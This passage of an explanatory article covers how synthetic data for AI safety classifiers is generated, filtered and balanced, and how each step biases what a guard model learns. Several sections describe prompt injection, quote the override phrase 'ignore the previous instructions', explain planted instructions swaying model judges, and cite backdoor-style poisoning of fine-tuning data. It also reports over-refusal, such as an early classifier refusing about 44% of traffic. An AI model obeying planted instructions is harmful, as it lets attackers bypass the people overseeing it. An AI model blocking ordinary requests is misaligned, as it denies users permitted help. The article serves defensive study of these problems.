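# Synthetic data for safety training: how role templates, filters, spot checks and class balance bias what a model learns

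## How a language model is used to make safety training data

Synthetic safety data is text that one large language model, the generator, writes to teach a second model which requests are harmful. Developers use it because they need thousands of examples of harmful requests and seldom have them. The developer then usually deletes part of the generator's output by fixed rules, removes repetitions, reads a small sample, and evens out the numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Each step changes the mix of examples and therefore what the second model learns.

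Two kinds of system learn from such data: guard models and assistants. A guard model is a classifier, often itself a small language model, that labels a prompt or a response harmful or harmless. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, call guard models the dominant approach to moderating what chatbots write, and note that they must be fast as well as accurate because every user interaction passes through them. An assistant learns from example conversations when to refuse. Both systems can let harmful requests through or block legitimate ones, and the second error is called over-refusal.

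Whether a conversation is labelled harmful also depends on whether the label describes the prompt or the reply. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and compared each prompt's label with a label for each of the 41,944 replies. The two labels agreed in 50.46% of pairs. The source datasets marked 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the replies went along with a malicious intent, and most of the disagreement came from malicious prompts that received a safe reply. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because two of the four source datasets used "malicious" to mean prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), which need not ask for anything dangerous. A guard model trained on prompt labels therefore learns a different task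 from one trained on reply labels, even if the conversations are the same.

### Why real examples are scarce

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier, reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and threatening hate speech in 0.017%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives similarly low rates, with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages and possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01%. At a rate of 0.017%, someone would have to read nearly six million randomly chosen prompts to collect a thousand examples. OpenAI reduced this work by using the current version of its classifier to select likely cases for labelling, which raised the yield up to 22-fold, but this method requires a classifier that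 has already been trained on some data.

Broader definitions of harm give higher rates, but most of the flagged examples fall into one category. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of ChatGPT logs that users agreed to share in return for free access, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns. Sexual content accounted for 88.51% of those, which leaves about 0.7% of all turns for every other category combined. In *ShareChat* (2025), Yan, Nguyen and colleagues ran the same tool on publicly shared conversations from five chatbots, and it flagged 2.9% of user turns. People who post their chats publicly seem to behave better, or to choose what they post. All these rates depend heavily on the detector. A second classifier flagged 8.12% of the WildChat turns, and only 3.73% were flagged by both tools.

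Real logs are also sensitive, since they hold names, phone numbers and confessions, and there are none before a product launches. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, say they used generated data because they had no logs before launch. A company with a running product may have plenty of harmless queries but almost no harmful ones. This was the case at JPMorgan, where Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, took 500 harmless queries from the logs of a financial search engine and had a model write all 500 unsafe ones.

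### From Self-Instruct to current practice

The main techniques date from 2022. In February, Perez, Huang and colleagues used a language model to write test questions for a chatbot (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, 2022). They gave DeepMind's Gopher model one line, the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, and sampled half a million questions. The chatbot answered them, and a classifier marked 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. The team then trained the question writer by reinforcement learning to provoke offensive answers. The share of offensive answers rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". They warn that a biased generator favours some topics and groups of people over others, and recommend generating many questions so that rare topics and groups appear at all.

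Markov and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-3 to generate training data for the cold start. Their template specified who was narrating, what had happened, what type of text to write and how well the narrator could spell.

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, December 2022) describes a loop that most later pipelines resemble. It begins with 175 hand-written tasks. In each round, GPT-3 receives eight instructions, six written by people and two it generated in earlier rounds, and writes new ones. A new instruction joins the pool only if its word overlap with every existing instruction is below a threshold. Rules also remove instructions that mention images or graphs, or are too long or too short. The loop produced 52,445 instructions. One author checked 200 of them, each with one worked example. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the instruction, input and output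 were all correct in only 54%. The data still improved GPT-3 a great deal, so a training set can be useful even if it contains many errors.

Wang and colleagues also found that when GPT-3 wrote the input first and the label second, the inputs leaned towards one label. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences. For classification tasks, they therefore fixed the label first and asked for an input to match. Mazza and Levi do the same for guard models. With this method, the label records what the developer asked for, which may differ from what the generator wrote.

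*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) applied model-written data to refusals. Anthropic's earlier assistant had become evasive because crowdworkers rated evasive answers highly. In the new method, a helpful but unguarded model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer using a written principle and revises it. The revised answers become training data. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and labels which is less harmful, as people did before. People still wrote some of the data, since many of the harmful prompts came from crowdworkers.

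*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open safety datasets. Of the 102 released since 2023, 21 consisted of prompts or multiple-choice questions written entirely by models, most often some version of GPT-3.5. The count excludes datasets released after 17 December 2024, and it is a poor guide to training data because 112 of the 144 datasets were meant for evaluation. The review found very few datasets of natural user conversations, and 113 of the 144 datasets were in English only.

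Recent projects generate data on a larger scale and take more care to pair risky examples with similar harmless ones. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 open models, each of which writes such pairs. Mazza and Levi train guard models on generated text alone, which can improve accuracy substantially. A small OpenAI model's accuracy on human-curated conversations rose from 52% to 96% for a rule about how a customer-service bot should handle repeated messages.

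### One pipeline from start to finish

The steps after generation are easier to see in a small example than in the big systems. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues, 2025) aims to train a detector for prompt injection. It uses no generator, and what it calls augmentation is joining two existing collections. The first contains entries from HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition in which people tried to make a model say "I have been PWNED", all labeled malicious. The second contains sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built on Wikipedia, all labeled benign. The researchers replace "PWNED" with random strings so that a classifier doesn't simply learn that word.

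Next they remove duplicates and drop competition entries from levels above 8, where attacks rarely worked and were mostly unintelligible. They also drop competition entries of ten tokens (words or word pieces) or fewer, because these tend to be greetings such as "Hello!". They remove newlines and non-English characters, then balance the set to half malicious and half benign, skim it by hand and delete a few entries that do not fit. They hold back a fifth of the data for testing and train four classifiers on the rest.

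Three of the four reached about 99% accuracy or better, including Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as independent evidence and ignores word order. The test was easy because one class consists of competition attacks and the other of encyclopedia sentences, so vocabulary alone nearly separates them, and the test set comes from the same two sources as the training data. According to the paper, the attacks cover only about eight types and the benign side needs more natural prompts. Lakara and colleagues, whose training classes also differed in origin, ran a harder test using only real queries, 467 safe and 114 unsafe. Their prompt-injection guard reached 95% accuracy.

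Chua and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate training data for a classifier that detects requests outside a chatbot's purpose. Their long instruction asked for chatbot descriptions, each with on-topic and off-topic user prompts. They varied the domain, length, sampling settings and random seed words to produce more than two million pairs of descriptions and prompts, with balanced labels. A developer can then apply light rules or human checks to these pairs. The researchers acknowledge that the generator may introduce its own biases and style. One of their classifiers caught 99% of the off-topic prompts in held-out generated data but 68% of the attacks in JailbreakBench, an outside collection of attempts to get round a model's safety training. Some of the drop must come from the change of task from detecting off-topic prompts to detecting attacks.

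### A formula for the finished dataset

Write x for a text and y for the label attached to it. The training distribution, meaning the probability of each kind of labelled text in the finished dataset, is then

p_train(x, y) ∝ w(y) · a(x, y) · q(x, y)

Here q(x, y) is the probability that the generator, or whatever source replaces it, produces text x with label y. The probability that the record passes the filters is a(x, y), and w(y) is the weight balancing gives to its class. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the sum over all texts and labels makes the probabilities add up to 1.

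The survival chance a must depend on the label as well as the text. In the prompt-injection pipeline, a is zero for a competition entry of eight tokens, while an equally short Wikipedia sentence passes the length rule. Duplicate removal fits the formula slightly less well because a record's survival depends on the other records in the set, so a is an average there. The weight w depends only on the label, so it cannot change the mix within a class.

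Bias here means the difference between the training distribution, p_train(x, y), and p_use(x, y), the distribution of texts and their correct labels when people use the model. Developers sometimes introduce bias on purpose, often for good reason. For example, they may make half the training examples harmful when only one in a hundred is harmful in real traffic.

The difference can take three forms. One is wrong labels, where the text is of a kind that occurs in use but its recorded label is incorrect. Markov and colleagues tried using twice as many generated examples as they had existing labelled examples. They labelled each by what its prompt had asked for or by the examples in that prompt, and performance fell. They suspect that label noise confused a model that already had good data. Smaller generated sets, which people labelled and inspected, had helped with rare categories.

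Another form is missing regions, which are kinds of text that people send but that are absent or nearly absent from the training set. The formula multiplies its terms, so if q or a is zero, the product is zero whatever weight the class receives. Shaheer and colleagues' eight types of attack leave such gaps.

The last problem is wrong proportions, where the dataset contains the right kinds of text, correctly labelled, in the wrong amounts. Perez and colleagues' questions about being invisible were good questions, but no real population of users asks them 78% of the time. Mazza and Levi name diversity and faithful labels as the two fundamental problems of purely generated training data, and these correspond fairly closely to missing regions and wrong labels. Their method sets the class proportions directly by drawing each label at random, with equal odds, before generating the text.

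### Measuring a classifier

A guard model's decision can come out in four ways. A true positive (TP) is a harmful text that it flags and a false negative (FN) a harmful text that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless text that it flags, and a true negative (TN) a harmless text that it lets pass. Three ratios follow:

- True positive rate, also called recall: TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful texts that the model catches.
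- False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged texts that really are harmful.

One of Shaheer and colleagues' classifiers, a recurrent neural network, caught 19,941 of 20,043 malicious texts and wrongly flagged 28 of 20,043 benign ones. Its recall is 99.5%, its false positive rate 0.14% and its precision 99.9%. The first two numbers would stay put if the test set held more benign texts of the same kind. Precision would not, because it depends on the base rate π, the share of harmful texts in the traffic:

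precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

If both error rates carried over to real traffic, which is a generous assumption, the network's precision would be 88% at a base rate of 1%. Naive Bayes, with a recall of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, would fall from 99.5% precision on the balanced test set to 67%, so one alarm in three would be false. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. At that base rate, even the network's alarms would be false about three times out of four. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

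On a test set with 3.56% harmful replies, Mishra and colleagues' best guard model had a recall of 0.876 and a precision of 0.749. About a quarter of its alarms were therefore false, even though these figures imply a false positive rate of only about 1%.

### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps are ordinary. A developer uses a language model to generate 12,000 records, half harmful and half harmless. Rule filters delete 1,200 harmful records and 150 harmless ones. Removing duplicates deletes another 1,300 harmful records and 850 harmless ones. The developer reads 200 of the remaining 8,500 records and finds 4 wrong labels, a rate of 2%. The developer then discards harmless records at random until the two classes are the same size. The finished guard model will screen traffic in which 1% of inputs are harmful.

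| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator output | 6,000 | 6,000 | 50% | q |
| After rule filters | 4,800 | 5,850 | 45.1% | a |
| After duplicate removal | 3,500 | 5,000 | 41.2% | a |
| After balancing | 3,500 | 3,500 | 50% | w |
| Traffic in use | – | – | 1% | p_use |

The average survival chance a is 58.3% for harmful records and 83.3% for harmless ones. Balancing corrects for this difference by giving harmful records a weight of 1 and harmless records a weight of 0.7, since 0.7 × 83.3% is 58.3%. This restores the original half-and-half split, and harmful texts end up 50 times as common in the training set as in use. But 2,500 harmful records are gone, and these counts don't show which kinds of request they were.

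## Role templates and topic lists: what the generator writes and leaves out

A role template is a reusable prompt that tells the generator whom to write as and leaves slots for whatever the developer wants to vary. The developer fills the slots from lists and sends each filled copy to the generator. The template and its lists therefore largely decide q, the mix of texts that exists before any filtering. A filled template for a harmless record might read as follows:

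> You write realistic test messages for a hardware shop's chatbot. Write one message from a retired electrician asking which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. He wants to store them safely. Use 8 to 15 words, in the style of a text message. Label: harmless.

| Slot | Filling | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A retired electrician | The generator ignores him or makes him a caricature |
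| Topic | Dangerous mixtures of cleaners | Topics missing from the list stay rare or absent |
| Intent | Safe storage | The message states its purpose more openly than a real one would |
| Length | 8 to 15 words | The text comes out longer |
| Format | Text message | The text is too tidy |
| Label | Harmless | The label records the request, whatever text comes back |

A real customer would probably ask which cleaners are dangerous together without saying why. A generator whose prompt mentions safe storage may well include that as the reason. If many messages are written this way, people explain themselves more often in the guard model's training data than they do in practice.

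The word "role" has three meanings here. It can mean the part the generator plays, which is a writer of test messages. It can mean the persona, or imagined user, which here is the retired electrician. It can also mean the chat role, which is the field where the dataset stores a text. That field is system (the developer's standing instructions), user or assistant. The finished message belongs in the user field. If a script saves the whole template there by mistake, the guard model can learn to recognise the template's wording.

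Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Harm-Bench*, keep these roles apart. They tell GPT-4o to act as an expert in online content who is good at imitating how different groups write, then describe the imagined author by gender, age, occupation and education. The model they train receives only the resulting text, inside a classification prompt, without these instructions.

### Counting the cells of a grid

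Suppose the developer in the running example uses 10 topics, 2 intents (one harmful, one harmless), 6 personas, 5 length ranges and 4 formats. Combining one option from each list gives 10 × 2 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 2,400 possible combinations, or cells, and five texts per cell make the 12,000 records. The label adds no cells because it follows from the intent. The developer can count the texts in each cell and request more where there are too few.

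But this only counts requests, and the generator may answer many of them with nearly the same text. Let r(c) be the share of requests that the developer sends from cell c, and g(x | c) the probability that the generator answers them with text x. Then

q(x, y) = Σ r(c) · g(x | c), summed over the cells c with label y

A full grid means r(c) is above zero in every cell, but it puts no condition on g. If the generator ignored the persona and format slots, g would be identical in all 24 cells that share a topic, an intent and a length. The 2,400 cells would then hold only 100 kinds of text, with 120 records of each.

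Real templates often allow far more combinations than a dataset can cover. Liu and colleagues print every option in their template, including 111 occupations, ten age bands and ten platforms. These options allow about 330 million combinations, but the final dataset has 18,000 texts. The lists also allow implausible combinations, such as a nine-year-old judge with a doctorate. For *The Chameleon's Limit*, a study of how well models play assigned characters, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,000 combinations of 26 personal attributes and discarded 856 after checking by hand for gaps and contradictions. Drawing evenly from such lists also distorts proportions by making writers over 85 as common as those between 18 and 24.

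Liu and colleagues report a sampling temperature of 1.0 with top-k set to 1. If that is correct, the generator always chose its most likely next token, so all the variety had to come from the slots. The reported setting may be an error, but top-k is worth checking in any pipeline.

### From written rules to training data

A topic list can be a few headings or a detailed policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a classifier should block and allow. The published example covers chemical weapons, and its blocked content includes stages such as acquiring, producing and weaponising tightly controlled chemicals.

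The list of allowed content covers harmless chemistry, such as cooking and school experiments; harmless material from other fields, such as gardening advice; and harmful requests outside chemistry, such as phishing scams and fake IDs. These harmful requests are labeled harmless because the classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons. A general guard model trained on the same data would learn to let phishing through.

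The researchers turn the lists into data with a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. It writes requests that span the categories, then harmful and harmless replies to each. Another prompted model removes refusals. The researchers then expand the data by translating and paraphrasing it, varying the system prompt and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination. They also add harmless conversations collected from contractors.

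An early version of the classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, the team made the list of allowed content much longer, reset the thresholds and generated more data with more kinds of augmentation. The new classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. With them, the system blocked 95% of test jailbreaks, compared with 14% without them. The improved method refused only about 1.74% of traffic when used with the early version's broader rules. Because the team changed several things at once, these figures don't show how much the longer list contributed.

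Gaps in the list may still matter. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited understanding, since larger classifiers generally make fewer such errors. Missing topics are another plausible cause, because most of the harmless chemistry on the list is household, school or industrial chemistry. In preliminary tests, the researchers reduced false positives by adding harmless categories that an earlier classifier had blocked too often, which fits this explanation.

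One team had mixed results with automated red teaming, in which a model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new attacks. It improved the early classifiers, but the team left it out of the later ones because the supposedly benign examples came too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisier. A model asked for a harmless variant of an attack may write a harmful one instead.

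The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), generates data the same way. It mainly changes the classifiers, which now read each reply together with the request that led to it. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. One of its classifiers, which needs little compute and reads the protected model's internal activations, stopped improving after training on about a quarter of the data. Later examples may have repeated earlier ones, or the classifier may have been too simple to benefit from more. Future work suggested in the paper includes using data closer to production traffic and generating examples aimed at the decision boundary.

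### Style anchoring and length drift in HaloGuard

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same idea to an open-weight guard model and divides the topics much more finely. Its developers at Astroware AI wrote 46 rule files, 29 for kinds of harm and 17 for harmless subjects. The files contain 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers list the words that harmful and legitimate requests share and the legitimate uses that are easiest to mistake for harm. For arson, the words include "accelerant" and the legitimate uses include fire investigation.

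Each subcategory also has slots for the shape of the request (direct, role-play or hypothetical), the depth of information (overview, step by step or technical detail) and the form of the content (prose, list or question and answer). With three options in each slot, one subcategory gives 27 combinations, and all 2,940 would give 79,380. The actual number is smaller because the developers vary the options with the risk. The most dangerous harmful subcategories get the full range, while a harmless subcategory close to a sensitive topic may get only direct requests for an overview. If this uneven coverage means that technical, step-by-step prompts are mostly harmful in the finished data, the guard model can learn to treat technical detail as a sign of harm.

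A finer topic list doesn't vary the style of the prompts. Generated prompts tend to be grammatical, explicit and alike, and a guard model can learn those traits instead of the policy. HaloGuard's developers counter this with style anchoring. They look up an existing prompt on a related topic and have the generator copy its length, tone and vocabulary as it writes a harmful request and a harmless counterpart in a single call. They also limit how much each large collection contributes, so that no single source dominates the style.

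Only some of the anchors are messages from real users. Of the about 161,000 prompts in the listed sources, about 10,700 (7%) come from ToxicChat and a subset of WildChat, the two sources taken entirely from real chats. Much of the rest comes from safety datasets such as WildGuard, so anchoring can pass on the style of those datasets too.

The developers found that outputs were roughly one length band longer than requested, so they request more short texts than they want. Suppose that half of all short and medium requests come back one band too long, and that a developer wants 40% short, 40% medium and 20% long texts. The developer should then request 80% short, no medium and 20% long texts. Half of the short requests will come back short and the other half medium, which gives 40% of each.

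With this much drift, the correction can't produce more than 50% short texts, whatever mix of lengths is ordered. If every output moved up a band, it couldn't produce any. HaloGuard's developers therefore add a rule that protects very short, fragmentary prompts. They also have a model rewrite some of the records to sound more human.

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 of 90.9 across seven benchmarks. The best competing open model has 7 billion parameters and averages 87. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The developers report no run that omits anchoring or the length correction, so it is hard to tell how much these methods helped.

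Familiarity with the benchmarks' style could explain part of the lead, since four of the seven benchmarks supplied anchors from their training portions. The larger HaloGuard model had its biggest leads on two of those four, ToxicChat and WildGuard. It also led on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which supplied no anchors, and trailed on Aegis, one of the four that did.

HaloGuard's results in other languages show that a model can perform badly even when its training grid is well filled. The developers translated harmful and harmless prompts from each subcategory into 46 languages, but the smaller model flags 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, against 16.2% in a mainly European group. The paper attributes this to the first two groups having the smallest shares of harmful examples, 28.7% and 30.1%. By its own figures, however, the share is even lower in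 the European group (26.7%) and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), where the model does much better. The cause must be something the counts don't measure, perhaps weaker translations or the base model's poorer ability in those languages.

### Attribute lists and scenarios

Liu and colleagues combine independent attributes in a single prompt to generate one short text. The attributes include the author's profile, the platform, the narrator's point of view and a way of evading moderation, such as replacing a sensitive word with a similar-sounding one or an emoji. They generate 3,000 texts for each of five kinds of violation and another 3,000 with acceptable content.

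*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) generates risky conversations between young people and chatbots in two steps. First, GPT-4o writes 20 scenarios for each type of risk. Each scenario contains a profile of the young person (age, gender, race and maturity), a description of the chatbot's character and a short account of the situation. A second model, DeepSeek R1, then turns each scenario into a dialogue of about five turns, using a definition of the risk and some real conversations as examples. The researchers chose R1 because it refused less often.

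Choosing each attribute independently makes attributes easy to count and lets the developer set every proportion, but it produces people whose attributes contradict each other, and one short text has little room to express ten attributes. Scenarios are more coherent and suit harms that build up over a conversation, such as grooming. But the generator chooses which ages, races and situations go together, so its biases affect the data before it writes any dialogue.

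Liu and colleagues tested one of their slots, evasion tactics, by generating the data again without it. They scored the trained models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six categories, on a scale of 0 to 1. Including the tactics raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.73 to 0.77, and four smaller models gained between 0.01 and 0.05. Generating more texts from the same template raised the score less. The Qwen model scored 0.74, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.75 with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 texts per category. The researchers didn't test age, gender, occupation or education this way, so their results don't show whether the author profiles helped.

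Yu and colleagues compared data sources by removing them from the training set. The full set gave an F1 of 0.88. Without the synthetic dialogues, recall fell from 0.89 to 0.67 and precision stayed at 0.88. Without the real chat logs, recall barely changed and precision fell from 0.88 to 0.80. The model seems to have learned what harmless conversation looks like from the real logs, and to have learned about kinds of risk missing from those logs from the synthetic dialogues. However, 73% of the test examples were synthetic and came from the same pipeline as the training data, which probably makes the synthetic dialogues look more useful than they would be with real users.

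The method produced usable dialogues for 78 of 91 risk types. Some of the missing 13, such as training on children's data, can't be shown in a dialogue, and the models refused to write dialogues for others.

### Whether personas change the text

Role templates are appealing largely because a new persona is supposed to produce a new kind of text. Xiao and colleagues tested a related idea outside safety. They gave 1,144 personas to eight language models and had the models, as each persona, complete a 44-question personality test, judge 131 moral scenarios and write three self-introductions. They compared the personality test answers with those of 2,058 real people.

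They draw a neighbourhood around each human's answers, reaching as far as the answers of the k-th nearest other human, where k is a fixed number. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one simulated person. Coverage for the eight models ranged from 0.06 to 0.80.

A model could have high coverage and still lack variety. Human answers varied along an estimated 14.4 independent dimensions, compared with only 7.3 for the model with the best coverage. One model exceeded the human figure, with 22.3, but it had the lowest coverage because most of its simulated people lay outside the human range.

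Xiao and colleagues call this loss of variety persona collapse. They also measured how many of the five answer options a population really uses. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of personas choosing each option, the effective number of options is

E = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄² + p₅²)

E is 5 when the population uses all the options equally and 1 when everyone gives the same answer. Humans averaged 3.69. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model tuned for role-play, chose the middle option 83.7% of the time and averaged 1.36. A developer could apply the same formula to groups of similar texts in a generated dataset to see how many kinds of text a grid has produced.

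As the number of personas increased from 50 to 1,100, the models' coverage grew slowly and stayed far below that of humans.

The models also exaggerated the traits that the prompt named. In the models that followed their personas most closely, the gap between personas assigned a high level of a trait and those assigned a low level was more than 6 standard deviations. For personality traits, a gap of 2 already counts as huge. Other attributes had almost no effect. A persona's political views explained at most 0.5% of the variation in its moral judgements.

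Of the three tasks, the introductions are the closest to writing training data. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of the variation in linguistic features came from differences between personas rather than differences between one persona's three attempts. The share was 22% to 51% in seven models and 17% in an eighth. Most of the variation in style usually came from chance, even though each prompt described a different person in detail.

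These findings may not apply to safety data, because none of the tasks involved harmful requests and the researchers trained no guard model on the output. Collapse also depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B had the least varied personality answers by most measures but some of the most varied moral judgements. Still, the study gives developers good reason to compare the texts from different personas before counting each persona as a source of diversity. A simple way to do this is to generate several texts per persona and check whether they resemble each other more than they resemble other personas' texts.

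Demographic assumptions are another problem when a model invents the personas itself. *The Personality Trap* (2026) examines them, again outside safety data. *Persona Generators* (2026) tries to produce more varied sets of personas, while Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas collection bases its personas on census data. Census data can correct the mix of people in the templates, but it cannot make the generator write differently for each of them. Xiao and colleagues saw collapse even though they had set the attributes themselves. The people who send harmful requests may also differ greatly from the general population.

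### Whether a "criminal" role shows how criminals write

When a developer asks a generator for a message from a fraudster, how much the result differs from real fraud depends on the generator's training data. Liu and colleagues came close to measuring this difference. They asked GPT-4o for texts that commit a given violation, though they didn't explicitly assign it a criminal role. Some prompts included a set of rules that annotators had written while reading real violations, and others did not.

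The rules contain much insider knowledge. For example, "Canada 28" is an online betting game, and "minesweeper" can mean gambling with the digital cash gifts people send on WeChat. Someone who only imagines how gamblers write probably wouldn't think of either term. The table shows the F1 scores of the 7-billion-parameter model after training on each version of the data.

| Category | Generated without the rules | Generated with the rules |
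|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Fraud | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Illicit advertising | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Pornography | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Abuse | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| No violation | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Average (macro-F1) | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The trained model had the rules in its own prompt in both cases, so the difference comes from the generated texts. GPT-4o needed little help with insults, which look much the same everywhere. It did badly on gambling, fraud and illicit advertising, where offenders use code words and established routines. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1 as the generator gave a score of 0.76, a far smaller change than adding the rules made.

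The gain of 0.20 is probably too high as a general estimate. The annotators wrote the rules while checking 2,000 candidate texts per category, and the test set is a sample of the texts they kept. The rules therefore include vocabulary from the test material and would help less on another platform or after the slang had changed. The violations also come from a platform's internal records, so offenders who escaped notice are missing. The acceptable texts in the test set are answers from Alpaca-Chinese, a dataset for training assistants, rather than posts from the platform.

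Even if these problems weaken the evidence considerably, the experiment suggests that a guard model trained on data generated from a role alone mostly learns how the generator portrays offenders. This may be good enough for crude abuse, but for organised fraud or gambling, the developer needs real examples, or rules written by people who have read them.

### Finding rare categories

The generator tends to produce common situations, so some requests are rare in the generated data even though the template allows them. An early solution was active learning, in which the model being trained helps choose the next examples. Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, combined it with clustering, which groups similar texts so that examples can be selected from every group. This yielded more examples of rare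 categories and a better F1 score than random selection.

More recent pipelines rely on lists. HaloGuard sets a target for each subcategory and generates more texts where the count falls short. This is simpler than active learning and makes shortages easy to see, but it only works for categories someone has thought to list. Clustering can find a group of texts that nobody has named yet, provided the generator has written at least a few of them.

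A developer has to look at real conversations to find the risks that the generator never writes. Yu and colleagues labeled 344 conversations from 15 teenagers and young adults using a published list of 84 risks to young people. They found seven kinds of risk that were not on the list, including chatbots that gave relationship advice or encouraged users to cross other people's boundaries.

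## Rule-based filters: injection patterns, refusals and malformed text

A static filter is a fixed rule that deletes records, such as a keyword list, a pattern match or a length limit. In the formula for the finished dataset, it sets the survival chance a(x, y). The rules in the running example keep 80% of the harmful records and 97.5% of the harmless ones. Such a gap is expected because many rules match wording that is more common in harmful text.

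### Why developers delete injection patterns

An injection pattern is wording typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore the previous instructions". A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text, and can mistake one for the other. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes this problem in systems that look up documents before answering, where the model may carry out an instruction hidden in a retrieved document as if it came from a trusted source.

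The same thing can happen inside a data pipeline. Suppose a record contains an instruction to answer "harmless". A model judge (a language model that checks labels) reads the record as part of its own prompt and may follow the instruction. If a later step gives stored records to the generator as examples, the instruction can influence that step too, so one bad record can affect many new ones. Even text without instructions can change a verdict. Rai cites a finding that adding harmless retrieved documents to the input of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, changed its verdict in roughly 8% to 11% of cases.

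Judge models don't always follow instructions planted in the text they label. Rai had one model generate 5,233 pairs, each with a user's question and a retrieved document. More than a third of the documents contained an attack. A larger model from another family then labelled every pair without seeing the first label, and the two labels matched for 95% of the pairs. But the attacks targeted an assistant answering a question, and an instruction written for the judge might have worked better.

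A model can also learn behaviour from instructions left in its training data. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which attackers planted malicious instructions in fine-tuning data and the trained models then produced unsafe content in response to a trigger. The risk is greater for an assistant, which learns to write replies like those in its data, than for a guard model that learns only to output a label. The survey names word lists, together with web-address rules and classifiers, as a way to remove harmful content from pretraining data.

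### One phrase, three filters

Suppose that 400 of the developer's 12,000 generated records contain "ignore the previous instructions". Half are harmful records that use the phrase in an attack, and half are harmless records that quote or discuss it. The table shows what each of three filters leaves.

| Classes the filter deletes the phrase from | Harmful records with the phrase | Harmless records with the phrase | Harmful share |
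|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| Both | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Harmless only | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| Harmful only | 0 | 200 | 0% |

Deleting the phrase from both classes leaves the model without evidence about it. The model's reaction then depends on what it learned in pretraining and on similar wording in the remaining records, such as "ignore" in other sentences. The developer can't predict that reaction from the training data.

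Deleting the phrase from only the harmless class makes it a perfect predictor of harm. A developer might do this in good faith, believing that any record labeled harmless that contains it must be mislabeled. The same imbalance can arise without a filter if the harmless class comes from a source where the phrase is rare, such as the encyclopedia sentences that Shaheer and colleagues used.

Deleting injection patterns from only the harmful class makes them a predictor of harmlessness. This could happen if a developer runs a judge only on the harmful records and throws out those that disrupt the judge. The trained model may then treat a real injection attack as evidence that the input is harmless.

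Most filters are less thorough than these. Let a_h be the share of harmful records with the phrase that survive, and a_b the share of harmless ones. Then

odds of harm after filtering = odds of harm before filtering × a_h / a_b

Suppose 200 harmful and 200 harmless records contain a certain phrase. If a rule keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, 180 and 20 remain, so the odds that a record with the phrase is harmful rise from even to 9 to 1. Class weights can't correct this without distorting the balance among records that lack the phrase, because they apply equally to every record in a class.

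The hard case is a harmless question that quotes an attack, such as a security student asking, "My notes say 'ignore the previous instructions' can hijack a chatbot. Why does that work?" If the filter has removed the phrase from both classes, the guard model has never seen a question like this. If the phrase is missing only from the harmless class, the model will probably block the student. If it is missing only from the harmful class, the student gets an answer, but an attacker may get through too. In the unfiltered data, the phrase occurs in both classes, so the model has to use the rest of the message to tell them apart.

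### When to delete and when to keep

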